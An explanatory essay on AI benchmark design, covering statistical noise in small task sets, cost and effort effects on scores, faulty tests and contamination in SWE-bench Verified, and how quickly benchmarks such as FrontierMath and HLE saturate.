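| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of real software projects | 132 | 15% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks by typing commands | 66 | 10% | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Does the same for scientific research | 70 | 15% | 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | 72% |
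| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answers short questions from memory | 3,000 | 15% | 48 (net score) |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers expert-level questions | 1,000 | 10% | 68% |

Tasks in which the model has to act, rather than reply, make up 60% of the weight. Their scoring rules show what they can measure that a question can't. FrontierCode grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it, and a single serious fault reduces the task's score to zero. AutomationBench gives no credit if the model breaks a guardrail, even if it does everything else right. A mistake made while working out a HotpotQA question has no consequence if the final answer is right, but a model that deletes the wrong customer's records while producing a correct report has done damage.

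Task scores also separate models in ways that question scores often don't. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67% but gets only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has the same format. Such a large gap is hard to explain by a single general ability plus practice with the format, so it is a small piece of evidence for what researchers call discriminant validity.

GDP.pdf is the closest of the nine to what TriviaQA's builders intended, because it tests reading. Its best score of 33% suggests that reading long documents is still far from solved. However, an answer must meet every criterion on the grader's list, so a model that reads nearly everything correctly can still score low.

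### Small samples and large bills

Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, so a score of 63% has a standard error of almost 6 points. The top three models scored 63%, 59% and 58% at launch, which is too close to establish an order. FrontierCode's leader is 4 points ahead of three other models, which is less than one standard error of the gap. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, both tests were stagnated from the start, with scores far from the ceiling and leaders too close to separate. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which averages out a model's luck on a given task but not the luck of which 70 tasks the builders picked. A 4-point lead on HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, is almost two standard errors of the gap.

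Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, and tasks are expensive. Claude Opus 5.5, the best-scoring model at launch, cost $10.04 per task at its highest effort setting, and experts also have to write and check every task. Short questions are cheap enough that TriviaQA has 95,000 of them.

Scores also depend on the effort setting. Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the index at the highest setting and 35 at the lowest, which costs about a tenth as much. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between Opus and the best open model. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at $1.27 a task. The software that lets the model use tools also affects the score, and Artificial Analysis supplies this software itself for several of the tests. A task score therefore describes a model with a particular budget and set of tools, and a buyer with a smaller budget may get a much weaker result than the headline score.

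Elo ratings, which AA-Briefcase uses, have a different limitation. They come from comparing two models' work and recording which is better, as in chess. The ratings have no ceiling, but an employer can't tell from them whether even the winner's work is good enough to send to a client.

The filtering problem affects even CritPt, the physics test. Artificial Analysis began with 70 questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. This keeps the score informative, but questions that all seven models consistently get right very probably have correct reference answers, so any faulty questions are probably all among the remaining 40. Two faulty questions would be 3% of the original set and 5% of the reduced one. CritPt revised its questions before this filtering, which should help.

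### When the tests are faulty

Automated tests grade coding tasks but can reject a program that works. Coding tasks therefore don't fully avoid the trouble with reference answers, even though a program either works or it doesn't.

SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, consists of 500 problems that users had reported in open-source Python projects. It is called "Verified" because OpenAI had paid software developers to check that the problems were clear and the tests fair. At launch, GPT-4o solved 33% of the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*).

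OpenAI had inspected 138 problems that its models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them had faulty tests. Some tests, for example, required a function name that was not in the problem description. These faulty problems made up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that always wrote correct code but didn't know the hidden details would score about 84% at most. The best score at the time was 81%. A model could close much of the remaining gap only if it had seen the original solutions, so a further rise could have been a sign of contamination.

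FrontierCode addresses both faults by keeping its tasks private and using a language model alongside automated tests to judge the code. Private tests make up 60% of the new index. Secrecy helps keep the questions new to the models, but outsiders can't audit the tests and must trust the builders to grade correctly. FutureHouse could check HLE's answers, and OpenAI could check SWE-bench's tests, because both were public. Publishing old tasks once new ones have replaced them would let outsiders inspect them, though late.

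### How long the replacements last

| Benchmark | First results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 39% (November 2023) | 92% (December 2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33% (August 2024) | 81% (February 2026) |
| FrontierMath | under 2% (November 2024) | 94% (September 2026) |
| HLE | 13% (early 2025) | 55% on the full set, 68% on HLE-Diamond (2026) |
| BrowseComp | 52% (April 2025) | 84% (February 2026) |

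The FrontierMath result comes from Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd, who had been more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of 2026. FrontierMath lasted only 22 months, even though its problems can take a specialist hours or days. SQuAD, whose questions take a crowdworker seconds, lasted about as long. Models passed its human score after about 19 months by exact match and just over two years by F1. These are well-known examples, not a random sample, but they don't suggest that harder questions make a benchmark last longer.

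A low first score is also a poor predictor of how long a benchmark will last, since FrontierMath had the lowest first score in the table. This matters for the newest tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a set of tasks in areas such as chip design, finance and biology on 2 November, with a best score of 12%, about where HLE began. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported a new leader, GPT-6.2 Astra. FrontierCode's best score rose from 46% to 49% within two weeks of the benchmark's launch, according to Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.2, and the top net score on AA-Omniscience rose from 48 to 67 in about six weeks.

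GDPx also shows that a benchmark built from tasks may not represent the work a reader cares about. Its builders picked the fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. That choice is defensible for an investor, but the score doesn't measure how well AI does an insurer's work. The 206 tasks are also spread across 11 fields, and about 19 per field is too few to say much about any one of them.

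An evaluator can grade easy material more strictly instead of looking for harder material. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives models 544 simple prompts, grouped into families of four variants. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. On single attempts, the five best models score between 96% and 98%, which looks saturated. When a family counts only if the model succeeds every time, the same five range from 80.5% to 92.4%, far enough apart to compare.

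Most of that fall is expected, since four independent attempts, each with a 97% chance of success, all succeed only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still useful to anyone who needs a model to work every day. But it also magnifies any faults in the test, because one wrong reference answer fails the whole family. Kelly and colleagues report that 73% of the wrong answers involve visual perception, which suggests a real weakness in the models. The best model fails only about ten of the 136 families, however, so a few bad prompts could account for many of its failures.
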